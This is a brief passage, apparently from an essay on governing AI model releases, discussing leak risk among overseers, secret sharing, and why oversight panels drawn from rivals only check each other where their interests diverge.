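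Letting more people read the files also increases the risk of a leak. If each of three overseers had a 5% chance of leaking something, the chance that at least one did would be about 14%. Pozen argues that the group that knows a secret should be diverse but doesn't have to be large. The log can have more witnesses than that, because they can't read the files. In secret sharing, adding participants can even make the secret safer if all the shares are needed to recover it.

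Rivals check each other only on subjects where they disagree. If the government and the opposition both want a national company's model released quickly, a panel drawn from both sides may be no better than one drawn from the government alone. A foreign testing institute or a competing developer would have more reason to object.
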